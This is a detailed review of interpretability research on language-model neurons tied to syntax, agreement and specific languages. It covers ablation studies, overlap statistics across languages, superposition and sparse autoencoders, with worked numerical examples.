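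A neuron here is one dimension of the residual stream at a layer's output, so Llama 3 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 neurons. Zeroing the 1% that responded most selectively to sentences made the models produce gibberish. For example, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% was zeroed. Across ten models, zeroing even the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on grammar tests, while zeroing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

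These neurons are evidently important for producing language, but contrasting sentences with lists of made-up words does not connect them with syntax specifically, because the two also differ in vocabulary, meaning and predictability. Random neurons are also a weak baseline, since some residual-stream dimensions take extreme values and any task may depend on them. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) added a second comparison, with the neurons that were least active during the task.

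Minimal pairs make the contrast much narrower. In *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron by how much more strongly it distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon than for others. They followed the high-scoring neurons through training and found that ablating them raised perplexity on grammatical sentences.

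Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the method most widely. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP, with 1,000 pairs in each. They recorded every residual-stream dimension at the last token of a sentence, took the absolute value and compared the grammatical sentences ($G$) with the ungrammatical ones ($U$) by a Welch t-test:

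$$t = \frac{\bar a_G - \bar a_U}{\sqrt{s_G^2/n + s_U^2/n}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of sentences in each group. For each phenomenon, they kept the 1% of dimensions with the highest $t$. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers of 2,560 dimensions, this is 870 neurons.

A high $t$ shows a reliable difference, which may still be small. Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on grammatical sentences and 0.8 on ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 sentences in each group, $t$ is about 4.5, much higher than chance would likely produce. But if the values in each group follow a bell curve, a threshold on this neuron would classify only 54% of sentences correctly.

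The selection was nevertheless consistent. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and selected neurons from each half, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their neurons, depending on the phenomenon. Two random sets would share 1%. As a control, they also divided only grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and repeated the procedure, and the overlap was 1.03%. The selected neurons are therefore not just dimensions that always have large or variable activations. The sets for agreement and filler-gap sentences also overlapped more than expected by chance with those from other collections of minimal pairs.

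### How much the models rely on these neurons

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the models use the neurons by selecting them on half of the pairs, zeroing them, and measuring accuracy on the other half. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.7 points.

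The loss varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B, 12.7 in Mistral 7B, 3.9 to 5.5 in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B, Falcon3 3B and Phi-4-mini, and 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9 points. The neurons selected in DeepSeek distinguish the sentences, as the selection requires, but there is little sign that the model depends on them.

The advantage over random neurons also depends on how many neurons the experiment removes and how it removes them. The table gives the average accuracy loss in points.

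| Ablation | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Removing 5% of neurons does serious harm almost regardless of which ones are chosen, so we can learn little about syntax from the test at that level. The last row is harder to interpret. Ablating to an average usually means setting each neuron to its own average, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues used one value for all neurons in all layers. This value is close to zero in five of the models, so the extra damage from ablating random neurons probably comes from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where the shared value may be far from many neurons' normal values.

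The phenomena with the most consistent neurons were not the ones where ablation reduced performance most. A neuron can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences because it responds to the violation, without helping the model avoid it. Even if zeroing a phenomenon's neurons reduces performance much more than zeroing random ones, the loss could reflect general damage to language processing. Testing the model on a different phenomenon after zeroing those neurons would help check for this.

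### Do different kinds of agreement share neurons?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the sets of neurons for all 2,211 pairs of phenomena. The overlaps ranged from 0.05% to 86%. The highest was between two tests of determiner–noun agreement, one that changes the noun ("these horse") and one that changes the determiner ("this horses"). No neuron in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, although one neuron in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52. This is evidence against a single set of neurons that handles all syntax.

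BLiMP groups its phenomena into 12 categories based on linguistic theory, and phenomena in the same category shared more neurons on average than those in different categories. Most of this difference came from subject–verb agreement, determiner–noun agreement, and anaphor agreement (as between "the girl" and "herself"). These three kinds of agreement also shared neurons with one another.

| Neurons for an agreement phenomenon compared with those for | Average overlap |
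|---|---|
| the same type of agreement | 23.1% to 68.9% |
| other types of agreement | 15.3% to 23.2% |
| swapped nouns and verbs | 13.3% |
| syntax other than agreement | 5.7% to 8.2% |
| chance | 1% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside language models, and they found a similar pattern in Russian and partly in Chinese. The control in the third row makes this conclusion less secure. They replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which kept the sentence grammatical but often made its meaning odd. The neurons that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13.3%, only two percentage points less than the lowest overlap between different types of agreement.

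They take the somewhat lower figure as evidence that the neurons respond mainly to syntax. But agreement neurons overlapped more with neurons for word swaps than with neurons for other kinds of syntax. This may be because agreement errors and word swaps both put an unexpected word into an otherwise normal sentence, while many other BLiMP phenomena change the sentence's structure. Some neurons may respond to an unexpected word whatever makes it unexpected.

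The comparison may understate the overlap with word swaps. Kryvosheieva and colleagues drew the altered sentences from all 67 phenomena, about 15 pairs from each, while sentences that test different kinds of agreement may be more alike in length and structure. A stricter test would use the same agreement sentences twice, once with the wrong verb ending and once with an unlikely verb in the correct form. For now, the 13.3% suggests that much of the sharing between types of agreement may be unrelated to agreement.

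Other work provides some evidence that models separate grammar from meaning. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models use largely different components for rules based on sentence structure and for rules based on word order alone. The components for structural rules were fairly abstract and not tied to meaning.

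Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated their search on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks separately. The search selected mainly MLP outputs for agreement phenomena, and mainly attention outputs for filler-gap sentences and other long-distance phenomena. A filler-gap sentence is one like "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. The selected outputs for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement were mostly in the last layers, with few in the middle. This fits Finlayson and colleagues' results for adjacent subjects and verbs better than those for separated ones.

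In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) object that this approach doesn't verify that the neurons directly affect the model's behaviour. The objection overlooks the ablations by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, but it holds for the shared neurons, which they did not ablate separately. They acknowledge that further experiments are needed to test how important these neurons are for agreement.

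Kumon and Yanaka swapped the outputs of whole attention heads and MLP blocks between matched sentences, much as Finlayson and colleagues did with single neurons. In Pythia 1B, the same three heads in the middle layers stood out across seven filler-gap constructions. Amplifying the components they identified improved the model's accuracy on grammaticality tests. They found no shared mechanism for words like "any", which need a context such as a negation or a question.

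An attention head can write different content into the residual stream for each construction, so a search for the most selective neurons may find few in common between two constructions that depend on the same head. Low overlap between neurons is therefore weak evidence that a model processes two constructions separately.

### Neurons that follow the rhythm of phrases and sentences

Minimal pairs depend on errors, but a model also has to group the words of correct sentences into phrases. In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that follow this grouping. They strung together four-word sentences such as "fat rat sensed fear", each made of two two-word phrases, and recorded every neuron's activation at each word. They treated the words as arriving at four per second, so sentences repeat at 1 Hz and phrases at 2 Hz. A Fourier transform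 then shows how strongly a neuron's activation repeats at each rate.

If a neuron takes the values $a_1$ to $a_4$ on the four words of every sentence, its strength at the two rates is proportional to

$$\text{1 Hz: } \sqrt{(a_1-a_3)^2 + (a_2-a_4)^2}, \qquad \text{2 Hz: } |a_1 - a_2 + a_3 - a_4|.$$

Three invented neurons show what this picks up:

| Active on | Activations | 1 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
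| the first phrase | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| the end of each phrase | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| the end of the sentence | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

An and colleagues first kept neurons whose signal at 1 or 2 Hz was outside the range from 1,000 shuffles of the activations. They then measured how much each neuron's signal differed from its signal on sentences with the words in random order. A neuron counted as a sentence or phrase neuron if this difference was more than two standard deviations above the average at the relevant rate.

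All six models tested had sentence neurons, phrase neurons and neurons that followed both. These were mainly in later layers in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, in middle layers in GPT-2, and in early layers in Gemma. Layers with many sentence neurons also tended to have many phrase neurons, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. The same peaks appeared in more natural sentences of eight or nine words, but were weaker in Wikipedia sentences.

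The neurons may respond to parts of speech rather than phrases. In "fat rat sensed fear", the second and fourth words are nouns, and the other English sentences in the main set follow the same pattern. A neuron that responds to every noun would produce exactly the second row of the table and count as a phrase neuron. The word-order control can't rule this out, because random order breaks up the pattern of nouns along with the phrases. A better control would keep the parts of speech in place while changing how the words group into phrases.

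An and colleagues also suggest that newer models devote fewer neurons to syntax, because the highest share in any layer fell from 11% in Llama 2 to 4.5% in Llama 3.1. But they defined these neurons relative to each model's average, so if the differences followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of neurons would exceed the cut-off in any model. A lower peak may mean only that the neurons are spread over more layers. An and colleagues did not ablate the neurons, so it is unclear whether the models use them.

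### What editing a number neuron shows

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller set of neurons for determiner–noun agreement. Earlier work had argued that transformers store individual facts, such as the capital of Canada, in a handful of MLP neurons. Niu and colleagues applied that work's search method to grammar. They had BERT fill in the determiner in sentences like "Carl cures those horses" and scored every MLP neuron by integrated gradients, the method that Saki Norouzi and colleagues later used for parts of speech. They kept neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts, adjusting the threshold until two to five remained.

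The search found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones, both in BERT's upper layers. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those". The singular neuron appeared for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that". Neither appeared for determiners of the opposite number.

Zeroing the plural neuron made plural determiners less likely and most singular ones more likely. This also held for words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several", while the probabilities of words without a preference for either number changed little. By the standards of the earlier sections, this is a good neuron for number, since it generalises to new words and affects the output in the expected direction.

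Niu and colleagues nevertheless doubt that it represents a grammatical rule. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, and that word tends to occur with plural nouns but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). Other words with a similar tendency, such as "unified" and "sole", shifted too. They conclude that the neuron stores patterns of which words occur together. However, BERT learned to predict missing words, and a neuron that detects plural nouns would help it predict any word that often accompanies them. The neuron may therefore still detect number, even though the shift in "scattered" shows that its output isn't purely grammatical.

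They also object that the edits rarely change the model's choice. On the main test, BERT chose the correct determiner 100% of the time before the edit and 94.8% after it. On three related tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. They infer that the neurons hold concentrated information but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

Accuracy is a demanding measure here because BERT starts out so confident. If it prefers "those" to "that" by 500 to 1, an edit that reduces this to 50 to 1 removes most of the preference in relative terms but doesn't change the answer. By Finlayson and colleagues' measure, this edit would be a ninefold increase in the odds of the wrong word. Other neurons may also carry the same information, as in the redundant code.

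Niu and colleagues also tested an editing method called ROME, which changes a model's MLP weights instead of its activations. They edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit carried over to some other sentences with "authors" as the subject, but "The pilots near the dancers" still took "are". The edit changed the verb form that follows a particular subject but left the model's general handling of agreement intact.

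The plural neuron affects many determiners, so it is more general than this edit, but one neuron rarely decides the outcome. Agreement circuits in a more recent model contain about 200 MLP neurons. If BERT uses a similar number, zeroing one or two would probably shift the probabilities but seldom change the chosen word.

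## Neurons shared between languages and neurons specific to one language

A single model can learn dozens of languages, most of which distinguish singular from plural. It could use one set of neurons for this distinction in every language, or a separate set for each. Researchers usually investigate this by ranking neurons for the same property in two languages and counting how many are near the top of both lists.

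### How much overlap chance predicts

Two random lists of $a$ and $b$ neurons, drawn from the same $N$, share $ab/N$ neurons on average. Two random lists of 100 neurons from 768 therefore share 13, give or take about 3. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov found that the Probeless lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 neurons. The ranking by linear-probe weights gave less overlap between languages, and the Gaussian ranking gave almost none.

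These results may differ so much because the methods choose neurons differently. The Gaussian search skips near-copies, so it can pick one copy in Spanish and another in French. With Probeless, a neuron with widely varying activations can rank high for any property in any language. In XLM-R, every pair of lists overlapped at least as much as chance predicts, even when the lists were for different properties. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some neurons encode several properties, but neurons with large variance would produce the same pattern. In multilingual BERT, some pairs overlapped less than chance predicts, so variance is unlikely to explain all 70 shared neurons.

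### Fourteen properties in 43 languages

*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison. They used the latent-variable probe, which trains on changing subsets of neurons, to study 14 grammatical properties in treebanks from 43 languages. For each property in each language, they selected 50 neurons from the final layer of multilingual BERT and of two sizes of XLM-R. They kept all forms of a word in the same data split so that a probe couldn't score well by memorising words.

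On average, two languages shared about 10 of their 50 neurons (20%), compared with the 3.3 expected by chance in a layer of 768. To judge individual pairs of languages, Stańczak and colleagues estimated how often random lists would overlap as much. They corrected for the large number of tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method, in which the smallest of $t$ p-values must be below $0.05/t$, the next below $0.05/(t-1)$, and so on until one fails. The table shows the percentage of language pairs with significant overlap for seven of the properties.

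| Property | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Comparison ("big", "bigger") | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. In a layer of 768 neurons, a pair of languages tested alone would need 7 shared neurons to pass. If the correction covers each property separately, the first of 10 pairs needs 9 and the first of 666 pairs needs 12. Two languages that share 10 neurons, three times the chance level, could therefore pass the test for comparison but fail it for number. A low percentage in the table doesn't mean the languages share only as many neurons as chance predicts.

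Properties with more possible values, such as case, tended to have less overlap, although number and person were exceptions. Languages in the same genus (a close grouping such as Baltic or Slavic) shared more neurons, and so did most languages with similar syntax. Overlap also correlated strongly with how much text in a language the model had trained on. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that more data produces better representations, which are also more likely to be shared. They note that the same factors predict how well a model transfers a skill from one language to another.

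They also conclude that the larger XLM-R shares fewer neurons between languages than the smaller one, perhaps because a model with less capacity has to reuse them. The table shows the reverse for number and part of speech, the two properties with the most pairs. This may be partly because the larger model has 1,024 neurons in its final layer, so only 2.4 shared neurons would be expected by chance and a smaller overlap is significant.

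### Agreement neurons in several languages

The overlaps described so far are between neurons that predict a property, but the model may not use those neurons. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for neurons that affect the model's choice of verb. They used causal mediation, which gives a neuron the activation it would have if the subject were plural instead of singular, or singular instead of plural. They translated English test sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They then compared multilingual BERT, a masked model that fills in missing words, with XGLM, an autoregressive model that predicts the next token.

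For each language and sentence structure, they took the 30 neurons with the largest effects from any layer. Two random sets of 30 from multilingual BERT's 9,984 neurons would share at least one neuron 8.6% of the time. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significant for every structure. In multilingual BERT, it was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase before the verb and other sentences where something separates the subject and verb. Even in XGLM, different languages shared far fewer neurons than different structures within one language, so most agreement neurons were specific to a language.

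Part of this specificity may come from vocabulary, since translating a sentence also changes its words. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the English nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the top neurons for the same structure changed noticeably, especially in multilingual BERT. English shared the most neurons with French, although English grammar is historically closer to German and Dutch. Mueller and colleagues point to the large shared vocabulary and similar word order of English and French.

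XGLM and multilingual BERT also differed in how many neurons they used. Mueller and colleagues swapped neurons in growing groups, starting with the most influential. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effect in multilingual BERT peaked when they had swapped 3% to 9% of neurons in English, German and Dutch, but only at 30% in French. In XGLM it peaked at 17% to 38%. When a relative clause came between subject and verb, the effect in XGLM kept growing with almost every group they added, which suggests a much more distributed mechanism.

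In multilingual BERT, swapping the best group multiplied the relative odds of the wrong verb by about 340, while swapping all neurons together had almost no effect. Mueller and colleagues infer that many other neurons weakly favour the wrong form and cancel out the strong ones. If so, testing only the model's final choices would underestimate how sensitive its neurons are to agreement.

They attribute the contrast between XGLM and multilingual BERT partly to their training tasks. This explanation is uncertain because they tested one multilingual model of each kind, and the two also differ in size and training data. Stańczak and colleagues found more sharing in XLM-R, which is also a masked model, than in multilingual BERT.

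Kryvosheieva and colleagues extended their comparison of agreement neurons to other languages in Gemma 3 4B, again taking the 1% of residual-stream dimensions that best distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The overlap with English agreement neurons was 9.99% for Russian and 2.22% for Chinese, against 1% by chance. Unreliable selection can't explain the low overlap, because lists from two halves of the data for the same phenomenon shared 66% of their neurons in Russian and 82% in Chinese.

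However, the comparison with Chinese mixes different kinds of agreement. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, and one of the Chinese tests concerns classifiers, words that must suit the noun being counted and have no close equivalent in English. A fairer test used subject–verb number agreement in 90 languages. The overlaps ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 1,586 pairs from the 57 languages with complete syntactic data and found that overlap rose with syntactic similarity.

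Languages with similar syntax often also share vocabulary and an alphabet, so this correlation doesn't show that syntax is the cause. Not every study finds the same pattern, either. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites 2024 work by Wang and colleagues, which found that similar languages did not necessarily share many neurons in the multilingual model BLOOM.

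### Selecting neurons for one language

Other researchers have searched for neurons that respond to a language as such, like the French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia. The most common method comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and recorded how often each MLP neuron's activation was above zero. If $p^k$ is this share for language $k$, they divide by the sum over all languages and compute the entropy:

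$$p'^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_{l} p^l}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'^k \log p'^k.$$

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is zero for a neuron that is active in only one language and highest for one that is equally active in all of them. Here are four invented neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | English | Chinese | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 2% | 60% | 3% | 0.32 |
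| n2 | 2% | 60% | 58% | 0.77 |
| n3 | 55% | 60% | 58% | 1.10 |
| n4 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.32 |

Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also require a neuron to be active on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language, which excludes n4. This minimum was 51.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

A neuron like n2 can still have one of the lowest scores when many languages are compared. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method would then count the neuron as specific to both Chinese and Japanese. The scores also depend on which languages are compared. Without Japanese, n2 would look as specific to Chinese as n1.

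In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese each had between 4,980 and 6,154, but English had only 836. Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data. Alternatively, the neurons Llama uses for English may also be active on other languages, which would make their entropy too high for the method to select them.

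The selected neurons are mainly in the early and late layers. The second layer has about 7,000 and each of the last four has over 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. Tang and colleagues found that the vectors for translations of the same text are most similar in the middle layers. They infer that the early layers convert each language into a common representation, and the last layers convert it back into words. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) likewise reports neurons that move a model's internal vectors between regions for different languages, though not all of these neurons are specific to one language.

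### Switching a language off and on

When Tang and colleagues set a language's neurons to zero, perplexity rose mostly for that language. They also had Llama 2 answer open-ended questions and GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
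| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Answers in each language got worst when that language's own neurons were removed, while removing random neurons made little difference. But French answers were almost as bad without the Spanish neurons (2.57) as without the French ones (2.50), so "language-specific" is too strong a term for these two languages. The Chinese and Japanese sets had about 25% of their neurons in common, which Tang and colleagues link to shared characters.

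Some neurons may be specific to a script rather than a language. Without the neurons for Simplified Chinese, Llama answered one question in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese, which has different characters for many of the same words. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to neurons and sparse autoencoder features, and concludes that multilingual models encode script more than linguistic structure.

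Activating a language's neurons can correct a model that answers in the wrong language. Llama 2 answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian 40% of the time. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text increased this to 99%. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97%. For the other four languages, it was between 73% and 87% before the change and between 90% and 100% after. The quality scores GPT-4 gave the answers improved slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese. Tang and colleagues also got Llama to answer a Spanish question in Chinese by switching off the Spanish neurons and activating the Chinese ones.

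Controlling the output language this way is much more reliable than the earlier edits of tense or gender, but it involves thousands of neurons. The output language is localised in the sense that these neurons are a tiny share of the network, but nothing here suggests that it depends on only a handful of neurons.

### Better output in a language, but not better understanding

If these neurons hold a model's knowledge of a language, strengthening them might improve its performance on tasks in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them in other languages with the target language's neurons set to a fixed value, such as their average or 90th-percentile activation on Wikipedia text in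 that language.

On XNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the best edit raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and many edits lowered it. On XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the effects were larger but inconsistent. Setting Llama's Chinese neurons to their averages reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%. The same edit to neurons chosen by another method raised the share to 61% in Llama but lowered it from 47% to 46% in Mistral Nemo. The two methods selected largely different neurons.

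Mondal and colleagues also trained the selected neurons on the task, using small added weight matrices. This didn't help either, and training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues suggest that language neurons are polysemantic, meaning they also carry information the task needs, and that setting them to a fixed value overwrites this information.

They also conclude that setting the neurons to zero does little harm to task performance, but their results support this only for XNLI, where zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected lowered the score by at most 1.5 points. On XQuAD, it lowered the share of exact answers by 9 to 33 points in all six combinations of model and language. XNLI requires only a choice among three labels, whereas an exact answer in XQuAD depends on precise wording in the target language. This difference fits Tang and colleagues' finding that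 language neurons in Llama 2 are concentrated in the first and last layers. If these neurons mainly convert words into a common representation and back, they may be necessary for using a language without limiting how well the model reasons in it.

### Dividing up a translation model

In multilingual translation, one model handles many language pairs, and training on one pair can harm another. Researchers have tried to reduce this interference by giving each pair some neurons of its own. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, first train an ordinary transformer on all pairs. They then estimate how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on language pair $m$ would change if they removed neuron $i$, whose activation is $h_i$, averaging over the $T_m$ training examples for that pair:

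$$\Theta^m(i) = \frac{1}{T_m}\sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}\, h_i\right|.$$

The 90% of neurons in each layer with the highest average importance are general and serve every language pair. Each remaining neuron serves only the pairs for which its importance exceeds 70% of its highest value for any pair. For example, a neuron with an importance of 1.0 for English–Spanish, 0.8 for English–Portuguese and 0.3 for English–Finnish would serve only the first two. Training then continues on all the data, with neurons set to zero when they don't serve the current pair.

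The average BLEU score across eight translation directions between English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch rose from 28.87 to 30.12. Adding small extra modules for each language pair, a common alternative, gave 29.65 and made the model 20% larger. The gain was smaller for translation from English into twelve other European languages, between 0.3 and 0.4 points.

Xie and colleagues then zeroed neurons in the finished model. Removing a random half of the neurons specific to a language pair greatly reduced that pair's BLEU score but barely affected the others. Removing a random 20% of the general neurons lowered every pair's score by about 15 to 20 points. But 20% of the general neurons is at least three times as many as half of the specific ones, so these figures don't show that general neurons matter more individually. The test also provides little evidence about how ordinary translation models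 work, since the additional training imposed the division.

In *Neuron Specialization*, Tan, Wu and Monz (2024) examined the division that arises without such training, using a model that translates between English and 30 languages from five families. The model's MLP neurons are either active or exactly zero, so the researchers counted how many sentences activated each neuron in each translation direction. In each layer, they selected the most frequently active neurons until these accounted for 95% of all activations.

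Languages from the same family shared more of these neurons, even when their scripts differed, as with Arabic and Hebrew. Maltese, a Semitic language with many borrowed words, had notable overlap with the Romance languages. Overlap between languages grew from layer to layer in the encoder and shrank in the decoder, much like the pattern Tang and colleagues describe in language models.

Tan and colleagues calculate the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. Each list contains about three-quarters of the neurons, so two random lists of that size would already have an overlap of $0.75^2/(1-0.25^2) = 0.60$. The differences between language families are therefore more informative than the absolute overlaps.

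Tan and colleagues then continued training with a separate mask for each translation direction, which restricts the first matrix of every MLP block to the selected neurons. The average BLEU score rose by 1.3 points from 27.7. Random masks lowered it by 0.2, so the gain depends on which neurons are selected, not only on the additional training. For translation from English into the languages with the most data, however, random masks raised the score by 0.9 points, half of the 1.8-point gain from the selected neurons. Part of the benefit there seems to come from giving each language a partly separate set of neurons, regardless of which neurons they are.

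## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

The rankings, edits and masks described so far all treat the single neuron as the unit to find or change, but redundancy and superposition give reason to doubt that it is the right one. Under redundancy, many neurons carry the same information, so calling one of them "the tense neuron" is arbitrary. Under superposition, one neuron carries parts of several unrelated properties, so a neuron found for tense is not specific to tense.

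### How many neurons a redundant property takes

Redundancy is common in the models covered above. Almost any 500 of BERT's 9,984 neurons predict parts of speech nearly as well as the full set, and removing any one of the six neurons that Llama 3.1 8B relies on after "an" has almost no effect on the model. Redundant neurons usually share only part of their variation, so it is hard to say how many of them carry the property.

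Suppose 100 neurons each average +1 on plural words and −1 on singular ones, with random variation of variance 1. If the variation in any two of them has correlation $c$, the average of $n$ neurons has variance

$$c + \frac{1-c}{n}.$$

Exact copies have $c = 1$, and neurons that vary independently have $c = 0$. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best possible probe on $n$ neurons is right this often:

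| Neurons | $c = 1$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 84% | 92% | almost 100% |

In the middle column, a probe needs five neurons to come within two percentage points of the accuracy it reaches with all 100, and 17 to come within half a point, roughly the margin that Durrani and colleagues used for BERT. Yet all 100 neurons are equally informative. A researcher could correctly report that grammatical number takes five, 17 or 100 neurons, so a count means little unless the margin is reported with it.

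### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the opposite problem, with more features than neurons. A feature here is anything the network represents by a direction in its activations. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 1 | 0 |
| Past-tense verb | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Question word | −0.5 | −0.87 |

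To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's own row and adds the results. The sum is 1 when only that feature is active and −0.5 when only one of the others is, so replacing negative sums with zero gives the right answer. The scheme fails when features occur together. With two active, each reads as only 0.5, and with all three the activations cancel to zero. But if each feature is active on 5% of words, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only 0.7% of words, so the network can represent a third feature with only occasional errors.

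Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This matters for the edits in earlier sections. Neuron 2 is the best single neuron for past tense, but setting it to zero leaves past-tense verbs and question words with identical activations, so the edit damages both.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argues that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, mainly because neurons can be polysemantic. One of its examples is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

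*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, however, that a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. If two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. A rotation would separate the features completely. No rotation can do this in the table above, because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

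### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative

If features have their own directions, a researcher can try to learn the directions and use those as units. A sparse autoencoder does this with two matrices. Leaving out constant terms, it turns a vector $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and then rebuilds the vector:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. In the example, an autoencoder with three features and $k = 1$ could learn the three rows of the table. For a past-tense verb, $h = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and the feature values are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. TopK keeps the 1, and the second matrix turns it back into $h$. Without TopK, the autoencoder could rebuild $h$ perfectly by copying each neuron into its own feature and leaving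 the rest unused, but those features would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on the outputs of every attention and MLP block in Pythia-70M, and smaller ones inside each attention head, to trace how grammatical number gets from an English subject to its verb. They expected the vector for "man" in "The man I saw yesterday" to carry a number feature from the start. They also expected that an attention head at "yesterday" would find the subject and copy the feature to that position, where a later feature would raise the probability of verbs such as "is".

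They found such features for plural nouns, for plural subjects of the main clause and for producing a plural verb. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. These results are consistent with the swaps described earlier for Pythia and two larger models.

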